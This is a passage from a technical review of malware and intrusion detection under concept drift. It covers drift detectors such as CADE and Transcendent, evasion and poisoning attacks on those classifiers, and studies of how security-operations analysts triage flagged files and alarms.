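Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, consider such a patient attacker, who changes sensor readings little by little so that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector raises an alarm. Their drift detector compresses samples and compares them with the centre of each known class, much as CADE does, but it combines two distances:

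D = d_R + 0.1 × d_E

d_E is the ordinary straight-line distance to the class centre. d_R is a geometric distance intended to reflect how the class as a whole is distributed. The reasoning is that a manipulated sample can lie close to a genuine one and still be in a region where genuine samples are rare.

On network traffic with two classes hidden from training, the detector found the unfamiliar samples with an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for CADE. With four hidden classes, the scores were 0.81 and 0.70. Kuppa and Le-Khac report that their detector remained stable when they manipulated 20% of the test samples in each class, while accuracy dropped steeply for other detectors that had performed as well without an attack.

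This makes the detector harder to mislead, but its output still doesn't show what caused an anomaly. The system also gathers drifting samples and, once they have moved far enough from the known classes, creates a new class from them and retrains automatically. An attacker might be able to exploit this by sending enough consistent samples to create a class the operator never wanted.

A drift detector can detect manipulation even if it wasn't designed to. The bachelor's thesis *Detecting Adversarial Malware Examples as Concept Drift* (2021), from the German security research institute KASTEL, tested CADE on Android malware altered to evade several classifiers. CADE flagged the altered files as drift much more often than unaltered ones, even when the changes were small. This supports treating drift alarms as possible attacks. However, an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and CADE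 evaded both by adding a median of only two features. Other researchers have since tested poisoning against CADE and Transcendent.

### What robustness costs

Most work treats drift and attacks separately, as *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) points out. Li, Akil and Bertino study them together in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026). They used AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that learns a common representation of older malware and newer samples, few of which are labelled. Each month from July to November 2024, they updated it with 500 new labelled samples, then tested it on the following month's samples.

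Li and colleagues simulated two attackers. One knows everything about the model and makes limited changes to the numbers the detector reads. The other sees only the detector's scores and has to produce a program that still works. They then trained versions of AdvDA on examples from one attack or the other. The table shows the averages for some of these versions.

| Trained against | Success of attacker with full knowledge, larger changes | Success of attacker who sees only scores | Unaltered malware caught | Training time |
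|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Small changes to the numbers | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Larger changes to the numbers | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| Altered programs, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Altered programs, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Protecting a model against one attacker gave it little or no protection against the other. The protection also did not extend reliably to a stronger version of the same attack. The model trained on small changes let through 3.2% of attacks of that size but 75.9% of the larger ones. An operator who assumes an anomaly is an attack therefore still has to guess which kind.

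The effect on ordinary detection also varies widely. Training on altered copies of the new malware cut the more realistic attacker's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% with almost no loss in ordinary detection. Adding altered copies of the old malware cut it by only another two points, and the detector lost more than half its ability to catch unaltered malware.

The 100% figures probably overstate the practical danger, because the attacker with full knowledge changes numbers rather than programs, and there may be no working program that matches the result. The figures for the other attacker may be too low, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that every version had caught. This made the comparison between versions fair, but it left out the files that were already hardest to detect. They suggest combining detectors trained against different attacks and treating a file as malicious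 if any one of them flags it, but they have not yet measured how many false alarms this would cause.

### Testing the three marks

If defenders could recognise adversarial drift by its three marks, they wouldn't need to presume an attack in every case. Here is how the marks apply to some of the earlier examples:

| Case | Only malicious samples change | Depends on the deployed detector | Aims to defeat it |
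|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's messaging app | No | No | No |
| New family that carries adverts for income | Yes | No | No |
| Old malware padded with an unused library | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malware packed to get past scanners in general | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Harmless apps published to poison retraining | No | Yes | Yes, but the harm comes after retraining |

The marks fit evasion well, but they fit poisoning badly because the apps in the last row are harmless and the detector judges them correctly, so neither the malicious class nor current performance has changed. Intruders can also manipulate benign traffic. *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, Baqazi's slides on a 2013 paper by Kantchelian and colleagues, gives a broader definition that includes changes designed to make future evasion easier. That definition covers the poisoning case, but applying it depends even more on knowing the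 attacker's intent.

Ordinary drift can also show the first mark, a change confined to malware. Chow and colleagues found that changes in legitimate Android apps had very little effect on their detector's errors, so an Android analyst should expect this pattern even without manipulation. Checking for it also requires correct labels.

Predict-Detect uses a drop in accuracy as a proxy for the intent behind a change, which a feature row doesn't record. But the Dnotua family also caused many errors, and the study by Chow and colleagues doesn't show that the family's authors targeted the detector.

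Dependence on the deployed detector is probably the most useful sign of manipulation, because a defender can look for evidence of it. If new samples fool the deployed model but not a hidden one trained on the same data, somebody may have tailored them to the deployed model. This evidence is weak, because a new malware family could fool only one of the models by chance, and a well-disguised file could fool both. Legitimate developers may also react to detectors, for example by removing a permission after a scanner wrongly blocks their app.

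Malware authors also react to defences other than the classifier. In *Adapting Malware Detection to Concept Drift*, itsmahbub says that malware in the Drebin collection that sends text messages appears and disappears in step with changes to Android's messaging system. Attackers and Google are fighting over a permission, and a classifier trained on the same apps would drift as a result, even if no attacker knew it existed.

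Researchers disagree about what to call such cases. *Transcending Transcend* describes the evolution of real malicious apps as "natural" drift, even though malware authors adapt their techniques to evade detection. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024), which presents the Dream system, lists new evasion techniques among the causes of drift. Sethi and Kantardzic would call many of the same changes adversarial if the attackers had first studied the deployed classifier. Korycki and Krawczyk reserve "adversarial" for poisoning. The line between malware evolution and evasion is therefore partly a matter of definition, which no explanation method can settle.

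How common attacks seem depends heavily on how "attack" is defined. If every attempt to get past scanners counts, much of the unusual malware is an attack, and presuming hostility is often right about malware but adds little to the verdict "malicious". Attacks may be rare if only changes tailored to one detector count. Under either definition, when harmless files could be part of a poisoning attack, the analyst has to label them correctly and also find out who published them and why so many arrived together.

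## Whether drift and manipulation leave different traces

If manipulated files looked different from files that had changed for ordinary reasons, an operator could sort anomalies by cause and would not need a default. Nobody has settled whether they look different, which is partly why the four views disagree. Most experiments compare manipulated files with unaltered ones, which are easier to tell apart than manipulated and drifted files.

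### What the features can show

Two files with the same feature row x get the same attributions regardless of their histories, as with the messaging app, the new family and the padded malware. Any other calculation on x also gives both files the same result, including a drift score, a p-value or a second neural network trained to predict the cause. This is the identifiability problem, in which no function of the features can distinguish between two causes that can produce the same features.

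In practice the causes may overlap only partly, so what matters is how much more often one of them produces a given pattern:

P(manipulation | x) / P(drift | x) = [P(x | manipulation) / P(x | drift)] × [P(manipulation) / P(drift)]

Suppose one anomaly in 100 comes from manipulation and the rest come from drift, so the odds of manipulation are 1 to 99. If both causes produce the input x equally often, studying the explanation leaves those odds unchanged. If manipulation produces x ten times as often as drift does, the odds rise to 10 to 99, or a chance of about 9%. An attribution method may help an analyst notice what is in x, but it can't add information that x lacks.

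The overlap also limits how accurate any method can be. Suppose explanations follow three patterns, which appear in 60%, 30% and 10% of manipulated files and 40%, 40% and 20% of drifting ones. With equal numbers of both, the most accurate rule based on these patterns alone is to label the first pattern as manipulation and the other two as drift, which is right 60% of the time.

This argument applies only to the features the detector records, so a defender can sometimes get around it by recording more. For example, the defender could check for code that never runs, as Melis and colleagues suggested. A defender can also compare whole batches, since drift and manipulation may produce the same individual files in different proportions. But attackers choose what manipulated files look like, so if defenders find a reliable difference, attackers have a reason to remove it, while a company updating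 its messaging app does not.

The usual categories of drift don't distinguish it from deliberate manipulation. For instance, "real" drift, as Alam and colleagues use the term, can include both new functions and deliberate evasion. Drift may also leave no trace. Michel and colleagues point out that it can make a detector's decision boundary wrong without changing the distribution of the observed data.

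There is little evidence about attributions in particular. Alharbi and Syed describe experiments on computer memory and network traffic in which altering an input changed its SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions without changing the predicted label. The experiments compared clean and altered copies of the same inputs, but didn't compare altered inputs with later ones that had drifted naturally. They show that manipulation can make an explanation look abnormal, but an update could do that too. Alharbi and Syed also cite research on forging explanations by manipulating inputs or models, so a normal-looking explanation doesn't rule out an attack.

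### Attacks on CADE and Transcendent

In August 2026, Yang, Lie and Papernot published a study of how drift detectors respond to manipulated malware. Their simulated defender uses a neural network to separate malware from legitimate files, and either CADE or Transcendent to detect drift. An analyst inspects the 500 most drifted files in a month's collection and blocks any malware among them. An attack therefore succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the file is not among those 500.

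The Windows files came from BODMAS, a collection of timestamped programs. The defender trained on about 22,300 files from before October 2019, and the analyst's 500 were drawn from 6,212 files from that November. The Android apps came from the AndroZoo repository, with about 45,500 for training and 4,103 from the later month. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data, trained substitute models on it, and used them to find one set of changes that could disguise any malicious file. The changes could only increase feature values. All results are averages over 30 runs.

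Against the classifier alone, larger changes generally worked better. With changes designed on a substitute classifier, the success rate rose from 78% for the smallest changes to 100% for the largest on Windows files, and from 72% to 99% on Android.

With CADE added, enlarging an already large change could reduce the attack's overall success rate. The extra changes gave files unusually large feature values, in combinations absent from the training data. CADE's autoencoder placed these files far from the centre of the benign class, so they were among the 500 selected for inspection even though the classifier labelled them benign with high confidence. The success rate fell faster when the attacker had designed the changes on a substitute classifier, because that method ignores distance from the benign centre.

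Transcendent could rate the same files as ordinary. In one version of the test it used the same kind of autoencoder as CADE, but it still measured distance from the decision boundary, so a file far beyond typical legitimate software counted as a very secure member of the benign class. Here is a made-up example with positions on a single line, where the malware centre is at −5, the boundary is at 0 and the benign centre is at 5:

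| File | Position | Distance from benign centre | Distance from boundary | CADE | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical legitimate program | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Malware with a small change | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Drifting | Drifting |
| Malware with a well-chosen change | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Malware with a very large change | 12 | 7 | 12 | Drifting | Ordinary |

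Attacks were much more successful when Transcendent used the classifier's internal features instead of the autoencoder's. The attacker had less distance to cover in the classifier's features because its training, unlike the autoencoder's, doesn't force malware and legitimate files far apart.

Disagreement between the two detectors does not necessarily indicate manipulation, because a legitimate program with extreme feature values, such as an enormous game installer, could also be far from both the benign centre and the boundary. Yang, Lie and Papernot did not test whether disagreement separates such programs from disguised malware.

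The cutoff allows a rough comparison with natural change because the attacker had not altered the files in the month's collection for the experiment. Every successful attack looked less drifted than at least 500 of those files. A defender who assumed that the strangest files were the manipulated ones would have checked the wrong files.

In the poisoning experiment, the attacker added the same changes to harmless files, which then entered the training data with correct labels, as in the advertising-library example. With the smallest changes on Windows, 1,000 poisoned files raised the attack's success rate against the classifier from 78% to about 86%. But when the defender also used an autoencoder-based drift detector, adding more poisoned files could lower the overall success rate.

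This happens because the autoencoder has to rebuild every training file from its compressed version, so it must keep different files apart. Space near the benign centre is limited. As poisoned files fill it, training moves files with the attacker's changes further out, and disguised malware ends up there too. In one Windows test, where the autoencoder compressed each file to eight numbers, going from 100 to 1,000 poisoned files increased the disguised malware's average distance from the benign centre from 1.15 to 2.33.

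With an autoencoder that kept 128 numbers per file, the distance on the Windows data fell slightly instead. A defender therefore can't assume that a large poisoning attack is easier to notice than a small one. Also, every file added during retraining in the experiment was poisoned, whereas a real update would mix poisoned files with genuine new software and malware.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, found that small manipulations can leave little trace in drift statistics based on a detector's outputs. They showed this on feature vectors rather than working files.

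### A test that worked on images

The best case for distinct traces comes from image recognition. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that compares a batch of new images with a set of clean ones. The test uses two measurements of the classifier's internal features, because altered images often differ from clean ones in how widely their features spread and how they respond to noise.

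The first measurement compares the spread of the two batches. For each batch it calculates

V = average similarity of an image to itself − average similarity between different images

and the test statistic is the squared difference between the two values of V. With a similarity scale from 0 to 1, an image's similarity to itself is 1. If different clean images have an average similarity of 0.6, their V is 0.4. If the average is only 0.3 in the new batch, its V is 0.7 and the statistic is 0.09. The second measurement adds small random noise to each image many times, records how the internal features vary, and compares those patterns between the batches.

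Zhou and colleagues then checked whether a harmless change in the data would set off the test. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For the harmless change, they used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection showing the same kinds of objects. For the attack, they altered CIFAR-10 images by at most 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Each batch had 50 images.

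| Measurement | Harmless batches wrongly flagged | Altered batches flagged | Altered batches flagged when the threshold allows 1% false alarms on harmless batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |
| Response to noise | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |

The last column shows that the two causes were almost completely separable in this setting. Whether they can be told apart is therefore partly an empirical question, and sometimes they can be, even without outside evidence. But Zhou and colleagues write that their method "tests distributional equality rather than adversariality", so a harmless change that altered the spread of features or the response to noise as much as the attack did would also raise an alarm.

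The result may not carry over to malware. CIFAR-10.1 is a mild change, since its photographs were meant to resemble the old ones, while a new programming framework or malware family can change a file's features much more. The image attack also makes changes too small for a person to notice, which tends to put images near the classifier's decision boundary. A malware author can make much larger changes, such as adding a whole library, as long as the program still works. The noise measurement would also need redesigning, since many malware features are yes-or-no values.

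Manipulated files are also likely to be a small part of any batch, but in the test of harmless change, every image in an attack batch was altered. In a separate test with stronger alterations, the combined method flagged 96% of batches of 1,000 images when 10% of the images were altered, but only 11% when 2% were. That is not much higher than its false alarm rate on clean batches, which is about 5%.

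Attackers who knew about the test could also weaken it. When they optimised their changes against the spread measurement, its detection rate on batches of 50 fell from 100% to 61%. The combined method remained effective against the same type of attack but detected only 45% of batches under a different type.

### When manipulated files stand in for drift

Researchers who want to test a malware drift detector need to know when the malware changed, and real collections seldom record this. Jurečková and Jureček therefore made the changes themselves. They ran the files from six Windows malware families through MAB-malware, a program that tries modifications until a chosen classifier no longer detects the file. They kept only the variants that fooled the classifier and treated them as the next generation of each family.

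Their drift detector learns if-then rules that separate a family from legitimate software. It learns one set of rules from the original files and another from the variants, and measures the share of test files on which the two sets disagree. For comparison, they split each original family in half and measured the disagreement between rules learned from the two halves. The alarm threshold is the midpoint between the two average disagreement rates. For example, if the rules from the two halves disagree on 2% of files on average, and the rules from the originals and variants disagree on 30%, any disagreement above 16% counts as drift.

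Jurečková and Jureček report an accuracy of 92.08%, or 38 errors in 480 trials. Eighteen of the errors came from one family, DCRat, while two other families had none. The reported accuracy may be somewhat too high because the threshold depends on the average distance to the altered files, which an operator wouldn't know before the change. More importantly, the experiment contains no natural drift. Every changed file had been altered to evade a particular classifier, so all three marks of adversarial drift apply.

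The result is evidence that rule comparison can detect this generator's output. Concluding that it also detects natural evolution requires assuming that natural changes affect the rules in a similar way, in which case the rules can't be used to separate drift from manipulation. Without that assumption, the 92.08% is little evidence about drift. Because the changed rules come from generated samples, an analyst reading them would learn which parts of a file MAB-malware tends to modify, but might mistake them for a description of how the malware family developed.

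In a later study of real changes, *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp used dated Windows files to check whether changes in the rules correlated with later changes in accuracy. In their best setup, which separated pairs of malware families over two-month periods, the average correlation was 0.42. With the type of rules that Jurečková and Jureček used, it was 0.33. When they instead separated each family from legitimate software, one measure of rule change had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another.

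These correlations can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 92.08%, but they suggest that natural change is harder to recognise than generated change. Kalný and colleagues list new compilers, libraries and functions among the causes of change, along with evasion, but their data don't record which cause affected which file. They justify using lost accuracy as a sign of drift partly by arguing that attackers modify malware to avoid detection, so their test of drift also relies on an assumption about manipulation. They suggest using simulated adversarial data for a more rigorous test. This would give exact dates for the changes, but it would again use one cause to represent the other.

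### Evidence from outside the model

When the features leave the cause open, an analyst needs a further fact z that one cause produces more often than the other. It changes the odds by

P(z | x, manipulation) / P(z | x, drift)

The best candidates are facts that an attacker can't easily control.

A popular program's update usually reaches many computers, while a file built to get past one company's detector may appear on only one. But Li, Roundy and colleagues studied program files on 100 million computers over 12 months and found that 94% appeared on a single machine (*Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*). Harmless files outnumbered malicious ones 80 to 1 in this group, so an analyst who treated them all as attacks would be wrong at least 80 times out of 81. Wide distribution is better evidence of ordinary software, though ordinary malware also spreads widely and an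 attacker poisoning the training data could persuade many people to install a harmless app.

An analyst can also look at which other files appear on the same machines as an odd file. *Guilt by Association* uses data on 10.1 billion files from 119 million machines to judge unknown files by their relations to known ones. If an odd file always appears alongside a well-known accounting program, it may be one of that program's components. This helps less with a file seen on one machine, which has few relations to examine. The method estimates whether a file is malicious, so the analyst would still have to distinguish natural malware evolution from deliberate evasion.

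Work on online accounts suggests that context can help distinguish drift from manipulation. Bayram and Cordy (2026) argue in *Feature-Context Consistency* that an account's behaviour and that of its contacts drift together, while a newly created fake account doesn't match its surroundings because the attacker doesn't control the existing accounts around it. On Ethereum transactions and Reddit users, their detector kept false alarms close to the intended 5% as the data drifted. A similar detector that ignored context flagged 89% to 100% of legitimate accounts.

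Their detector also separated fake accounts from real ones well, with an AUC of at least 0.96 for all four simulated attacks. But in two of these attacks, the fake accounts' surroundings were random numbers, which are probably easier to recognise than a real attacker's contacts. An intruder who takes over an established account also gets its genuine contacts. Similarly, malicious code inserted into a trusted company's software update would have the same surroundings as a legitimate update.

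A digital signature can show which publisher's key signed a program and whether anyone has changed the file since. If the odd messaging app has a valid signature from a start-up that announced it last week, it is much more likely to be new legitimate software. Trend Micro's *Naming the Unknown* says code signing is widely used to identify software files, but notes that it is also abused to distribute malware. Attackers can steal a key or obtain one under a false name. A signature also doesn't show the publisher's motive. Someone who publishes harmless apps to poison a detector could sign every one of them with a legitimately obtained key.

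Evasion often requires trial and error, which can leave a record. *Trident* (2026), a paper on detecting malware with behavioural features, cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, then revise the program until no scanner detects it. A series of similar uploads with fewer detections each time would be strong evidence of evasion. So would a group of new variants that appears soon after a detector's update and evades only the updated version.

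Developers who test privately will leave no record of their testing. If a record exists, it may show that they were trying to evade scanners in general rather than the detector in question. Dates inside files are also unreliable. Kalný and colleagues removed about 10% of their samples because the internal dates conflicted with the dates VirusTotal first received the files. After a model update, explanations may also look different because the model changed. Running the previous version on the same file is an easy way to check this.

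Running a program can show whether a change in its features is more than cosmetic. Alharbi and Syed cite research in which obfuscation defeated scanners that examined files without running them. If the padded malware sends the same premium-rate messages to the same numbers as an older family, its author has probably changed its appearance but not its purpose. A new family would be more likely to behave differently.

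Unchanged behaviour is still only weak evidence of evasion, because rebuilding a program with a newer compiler also leaves its behaviour unchanged, as the Tinba case showed. A sandbox can also miss malicious behaviour, as it did for most of the apps in the Android test described earlier. With poisoning, the files are harmless, so even a perfect sandbox would find nothing wrong.

Someone editing a finished program can change some features safely, but changing others would break the file. Yang, Lie and Papernot treat only 17 of the 2,381 features for the BODMAS files as safe to modify. Manipulation becomes more likely if those 17 account for nearly all of an abnormal explanation. If the other features account for it, a simple edit to the finished file is an unlikely cause.

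This check needs no information about users or publishers, so it is probably the easiest to add to an existing detector. Its main weakness is that malware authors usually have their own source code and can change many more features by rebuilding the program. Ordinary updates can also change the features that are easy to manipulate, for example by making a file larger. On Android the check may be almost useless, since Yang, Lie and Papernot assume that an attacker could add any of the 16,978 features in their data. The direction of the change could still help, because adding a permission is easier than removing one the malware needs.

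None of these signs is decisive alone, but together they can be stronger evidence. The rates in the following example are invented, since none of the studies above measured the real ones. Suppose features that are easy for an attacker to change dominate the explanation in 90% of manipulated files and 30% of drifting ones, which triples the odds of manipulation. Suppose also that 20% of manipulated files and 1% of drifting ones have a trail of test uploads, which multiplies the odds by 20. If the odds of manipulation start at 1 to 99 and the two signs are independent within each group, a file with both has odds of 60 to 99, or about a 38% chance of being manipulated. That would justify a closer look, though drift would still be the more likely cause.

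### The dataset that would settle the dispute

Measuring any difference between the traces of drift and manipulation would require flagged samples with known causes. Researchers would have to establish those causes without using the features or explanations, because otherwise a method could score well by repeating the reasoning behind the labels. For legitimate software, developers could confirm what they changed and when. For malware, investigators could use seized source code, build records or messages between its authors. For poisoning, they would need evidence about the people who published the files, since the files themselves may be harmless.

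The collection would also need natural and manipulated samples from the same period, flagged by the same version of a detector. Otherwise a method could learn to identify a file's year or source instead of whether it was manipulated. Simulated attacks could provide some of the manipulated samples, but researchers would have to check the results against real attacks to avoid repeating the problem with MAB-malware. Han and colleagues' power-grid logs are perhaps the closest example for drift in normal behaviour, but they came with no record of attacks.

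About 400 samples per cause would be enough to estimate a method's error rate for each cause to within roughly five percentage points, but finding that many samples with known causes would be hard. Trend Micro's *Exploring the Long Tail* covered seven months of software downloads and reported that more than 83% of the files still could not be classified as harmless or malicious two years after they were first seen. Showing why somebody changed a file takes more evidence than showing that it is malicious. The files with known causes would also tend to be the easy cases, such as updates from large companies and malware from gangs that the police had caught.

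With a collection of cases whose causes are known, researchers could hide the causes from two groups of analysts. One group would get the features and explanations, and the other would also get the outside evidence. The first group's results would show how much the detector's explanations help analysts tell drift from manipulation, and the difference between the groups would show what the outside evidence adds. Researchers would have to repeat the test with new attacks, because malware authors could also read the results.

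## How analysts triage flagged files and traffic

Flagged files and traffic usually go to a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks. Analysts there must decide, often quickly, whether each item is dangerous. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) note in *99% False Positives* that some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close. An analyst judged this way has little reason to investigate why an explanation looked odd after reaching a verdict.

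Suppose a drift detector flags the app from the earlier example, which sends texts, reads contacts and contains a popular advertising library. The table lists the triage steps in a typical order, with one possible finding for each.

| Step | Possible finding | What it means for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The app is 40th of 400 flagged files | Nothing yet |
| Grouping | Thirty other flagged apps have the same odd features | A file built to fool only this company's detector is less likely |
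| Reading the top features | Texts, contacts and the library account for the score | Every cause is still possible |
| Checking reputation and provenance | A start-up signed the app and announced it last week | New legitimate software is likely, but poisoning is still possible |
| Running it in a sandbox | The app secretly sends premium-rate texts | This rules out legitimate software, but not evasion or a new family |
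| Labelling | The analyst confirms that the app is harmless | This rules out new malware and evasion |
| Deciding on training | One unknown publisher released all the similar apps in a week | Poisoning is more likely, so the apps should stay out of training |

A correct label narrows the cause to two possibilities. A harmless app is either new legitimate software or part of a poisoning attack, while a malicious one is either ordinary malware or an attempt at evasion. To decide between the two, the analyst has to find out why somebody made or changed the file. If the detector used to catch an older copy of the same malware without the library, that would be good evidence of evasion.

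With network traffic, analysts often have no file to run, so they depend more on records of what each machine does and who uses it.

### How many files a team can label

A label budget is the number of samples analysts can examine and label in a given period. Herzog and colleagues assumed 400 a month in their experiments, and Li and colleagues assumed 500. Neither figure measures how fast a real team works, and the time per sample varies widely. The operator on the power grid spent about nine seconds on each log entry. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) allowed analysts about five minutes for each alarm.

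An unfamiliar program can take much longer. If it takes half an hour on average, one person working 160 hours a month can label 320 files, so a budget of 400 labels would take more than one full-time analyst. The main dataset that Alharbi and Syed plan to use has 45,000 files a week, so 320 labels a month would cover about one file in 600.

Yang and colleagues measured an analyst's workload as "inspection effort", the number of files the analyst opens divided by the number of files from the unseen family. On the Drebin malware, it averaged 1.00 for CADE and 1.29 for Transcend, so an analyst using CADE opened about as many files as there were to find. When they hid the Iconosys family, more than 97% of the first 150 files on CADE's list belonged to it. With Transcend, the analyst had to open about 350 files to find nearly the whole family.

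This measure counts every copy of the same malware as a success. An analyst would probably recognise Iconosys as a new family after a few files, but opening the other 140 or so still improves the score. At half an hour each, the 150 files would take 75 hours.

Extra labels also become less useful for retraining. In the test on the newer Marvin collection, the first 100 labels raised the detector's F1 score from 0.70 to 0.91, and the next 150 raised it only to 0.94.

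CADE ranks flagged files in a single list, with those furthest from the known classes first. Copies of one program have similar features, so they tend to appear close together in the list. Suppose a month's 400 flags include 250 files from one software update, 100 from a new malware family and 50 unrelated files. If the update's files are furthest from the known classes, an analyst who can label only 100 files will label 100 from the update and none of the malware. If the analyst first groups files with similar explanations, labeling five from each large group and all 50 unrelated files takes 60 labels.

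Grouping saves work, but it can also help an attacker hide malware among harmless files. If two of the 250 files in the update group are disguised malware, an analyst who opens five at random has a 96% chance of missing both. Using groups to decide which files to open is therefore safer than giving every file in a group the same label.

### A queue with explanations and drift flags

Alharbi and Syed propose a triage framework that ranks Windows files by priority. For each file, it also provides a list of the features that contributed most to its score, a measure of how well those features match known behaviours, and a drift flag. The framework uses features that others have already extracted and never runs a file.

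The priority is a calibrated probability that the file is malicious. If 1,000 files have a priority of 0.8 and the calibration is good, about 800 of them should be malware. Analysts often can't interpret a raw score this way.

Calibration depends on how common malware is. Half the files in the framework's main test set are malicious, but Alharbi and Syed cite one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones as closer to the ratio reported on company computers. If the calibration files are also half malware, a priority of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a file is malicious. At the 1-to-55 ratio, the same score would mean odds of 4 to 55, or about a 7% chance. They plan to repeat their tests with a smaller share of malware.

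The measure of agreement with known behaviours addresses a common complaint about attributions. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of alert-screening research, explanations often fail in practice because they don't use the concepts analysts work with. For example, an analyst thinks about stolen passwords rather than the size of a file's third section.

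Alharbi and Syed plan to have two people independently link features to entries in two public catalogues of malware behaviours and attack techniques. The framework then compares the behaviours suggested by a file's top features with a reference list for that file, which a separate tool has produced. The consistency score is the Dice coefficient of the two sets:

C = 2 × |mapped ∩ reference| / (|mapped| + |reference|)

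Suppose the top features suggest three behaviours: recording keystrokes, encrypting data and downloading files. The reference list contains five behaviours, including the first two but not the third. The score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 5), or 0.5. It would be 1 if the lists were identical and 0 if they had nothing in common.

A high score means the explanation is plausible, but the verdict can still be wrong. A legitimate backup program also encrypts data and sends it over the internet, so its explanation could match the reference list perfectly. A low score may only reflect gaps in either list. Adding a harmless library to malware might lower the score by pushing more revealing features out of the top of the explanation, but a new legitimate program with the same library could score just as low.

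The drift flag doesn't change a file's priority, so a team could reserve part of its label budget for flagged files near the bottom of the queue. Sethi and Kantardzic did something similar when they gave half their labels to samples on which two models disagreed.

Alharbi and Syed have so far published only a test protocol. They plan to measure how much of the weekly queue analysts must review to find 90% of the malware, and whether the consistency score separates correct high-priority decisions from wrong ones. The protocol does not test robustness to manipulation, so even good results would not show that the framework can recognise an attack on the detector.

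### What analysts want from explanations

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners, including analysts, engineers and managers. Fifteen thought that highlighting the most important features would help, and 16 thought that showing similar past examples would. One said he would investigate why the detector had let an earlier, similar item through. The detector might have improved since then or missed an earlier attack.

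Practitioners seemed less concerned about manipulation. Only four of the 18 named robustness against attacks as an important factor in choosing a tool. One practitioner wanted to know what had changed in attackers' behaviour and why, instead of retraining on the latest data. This is close to what an analyst needs to identify the cause of drift, but only one person asked for it.

Some of those interviewed also worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 248 people who work in security operations and interviewed 24, gives some support for this concern. Participants were willing to accept explanations from less accurate models if they seemed relevant and backed by evidence. An attacker may therefore benefit from making a file's explanation look reasonable as well as getting the file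 past the detector.

### Finding out what changed

Analysts get much of the information that settles a case from outside the detector. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. One interviewee estimated that 99% of alarms were false, but the interviews suggested that most false alarms were "benign triggers", in which a tool detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate.

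A furniture seller's orders for a "drop table" kept setting off an alarm for database attacks because the same words form a command that deletes data. Some benign triggers come from new behaviour, but others recur for years, such as alarms about old software a company has chosen to keep. The 99% figure therefore doesn't measure how often drift causes anomalies.

Several cases came from recent changes. One team investigated a flood of unusual network messages that turned out to come from a newly installed security tool. Neither the analysts nor the networking team at the next desks had known about it. Another team spent time investigating heavy traffic between two companies before learning that one had just bought the other. Fifteen of the 20 people surveyed agreed that keeping up with changes to the network was difficult but necessary for judging alarms.

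A good record of changes could have settled both cases in minutes. Checking such a record is the easiest way for analysts to confirm that normal behaviour has changed, though an intruder may still be active during a genuine update. Outside security companies are less able to make this check because they see only the records their customers share. Only two of the people surveyed used tools based on machine learning, so the study is better evidence of how analysts check alarms in general than of how they read attributions.

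### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Moosmann and colleagues tested whether analysts could both judge alarms and explain their judgments. They gave 12 full-time analysts six real alarms from the analysts' own centre and 30 minutes to judge them. For each alarm, the analysts said whether it was true or false and wrote why. The analysts had their usual tools, including a database of what each machine was for.

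The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%. Four of the six alarms were false, so someone who always answered "false" would have scored 67%. Analysts gave both the right verdict and a correct explanation in only 22 cases, or 31%.

Results varied widely between alarms. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled security scan as harmless, and eight explained it correctly. Eleven judged traffic from some software developers harmless, but only one could say why. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations. The three best performers compared several fields in the logs and checked them against the database of machines.

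The time limit may have made the explanations worse than they would be in a full investigation. Still, a team could produce mostly correct labels for retraining while its notes on causes were mostly wrong or missing, and it would need those notes to tell poisoning from drift caused by new legitimate software.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, came closer to asking about causes. Twelve security analysts and 12 students each sorted 16 simulated alarms into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives. Accuracy depended on the explanation they saw:

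| Explanation | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence level with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The form of an explanation therefore seems to matter, though no group worked without one. Rajhans also defined accuracy as telling real alarms from false ones, so confusing a benign anomaly with a false positive may not have counted as an error. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of intrusion alarms with added context, is weaker evidence about professionals because only one of its 13 participants had used an intrusion detection system before.

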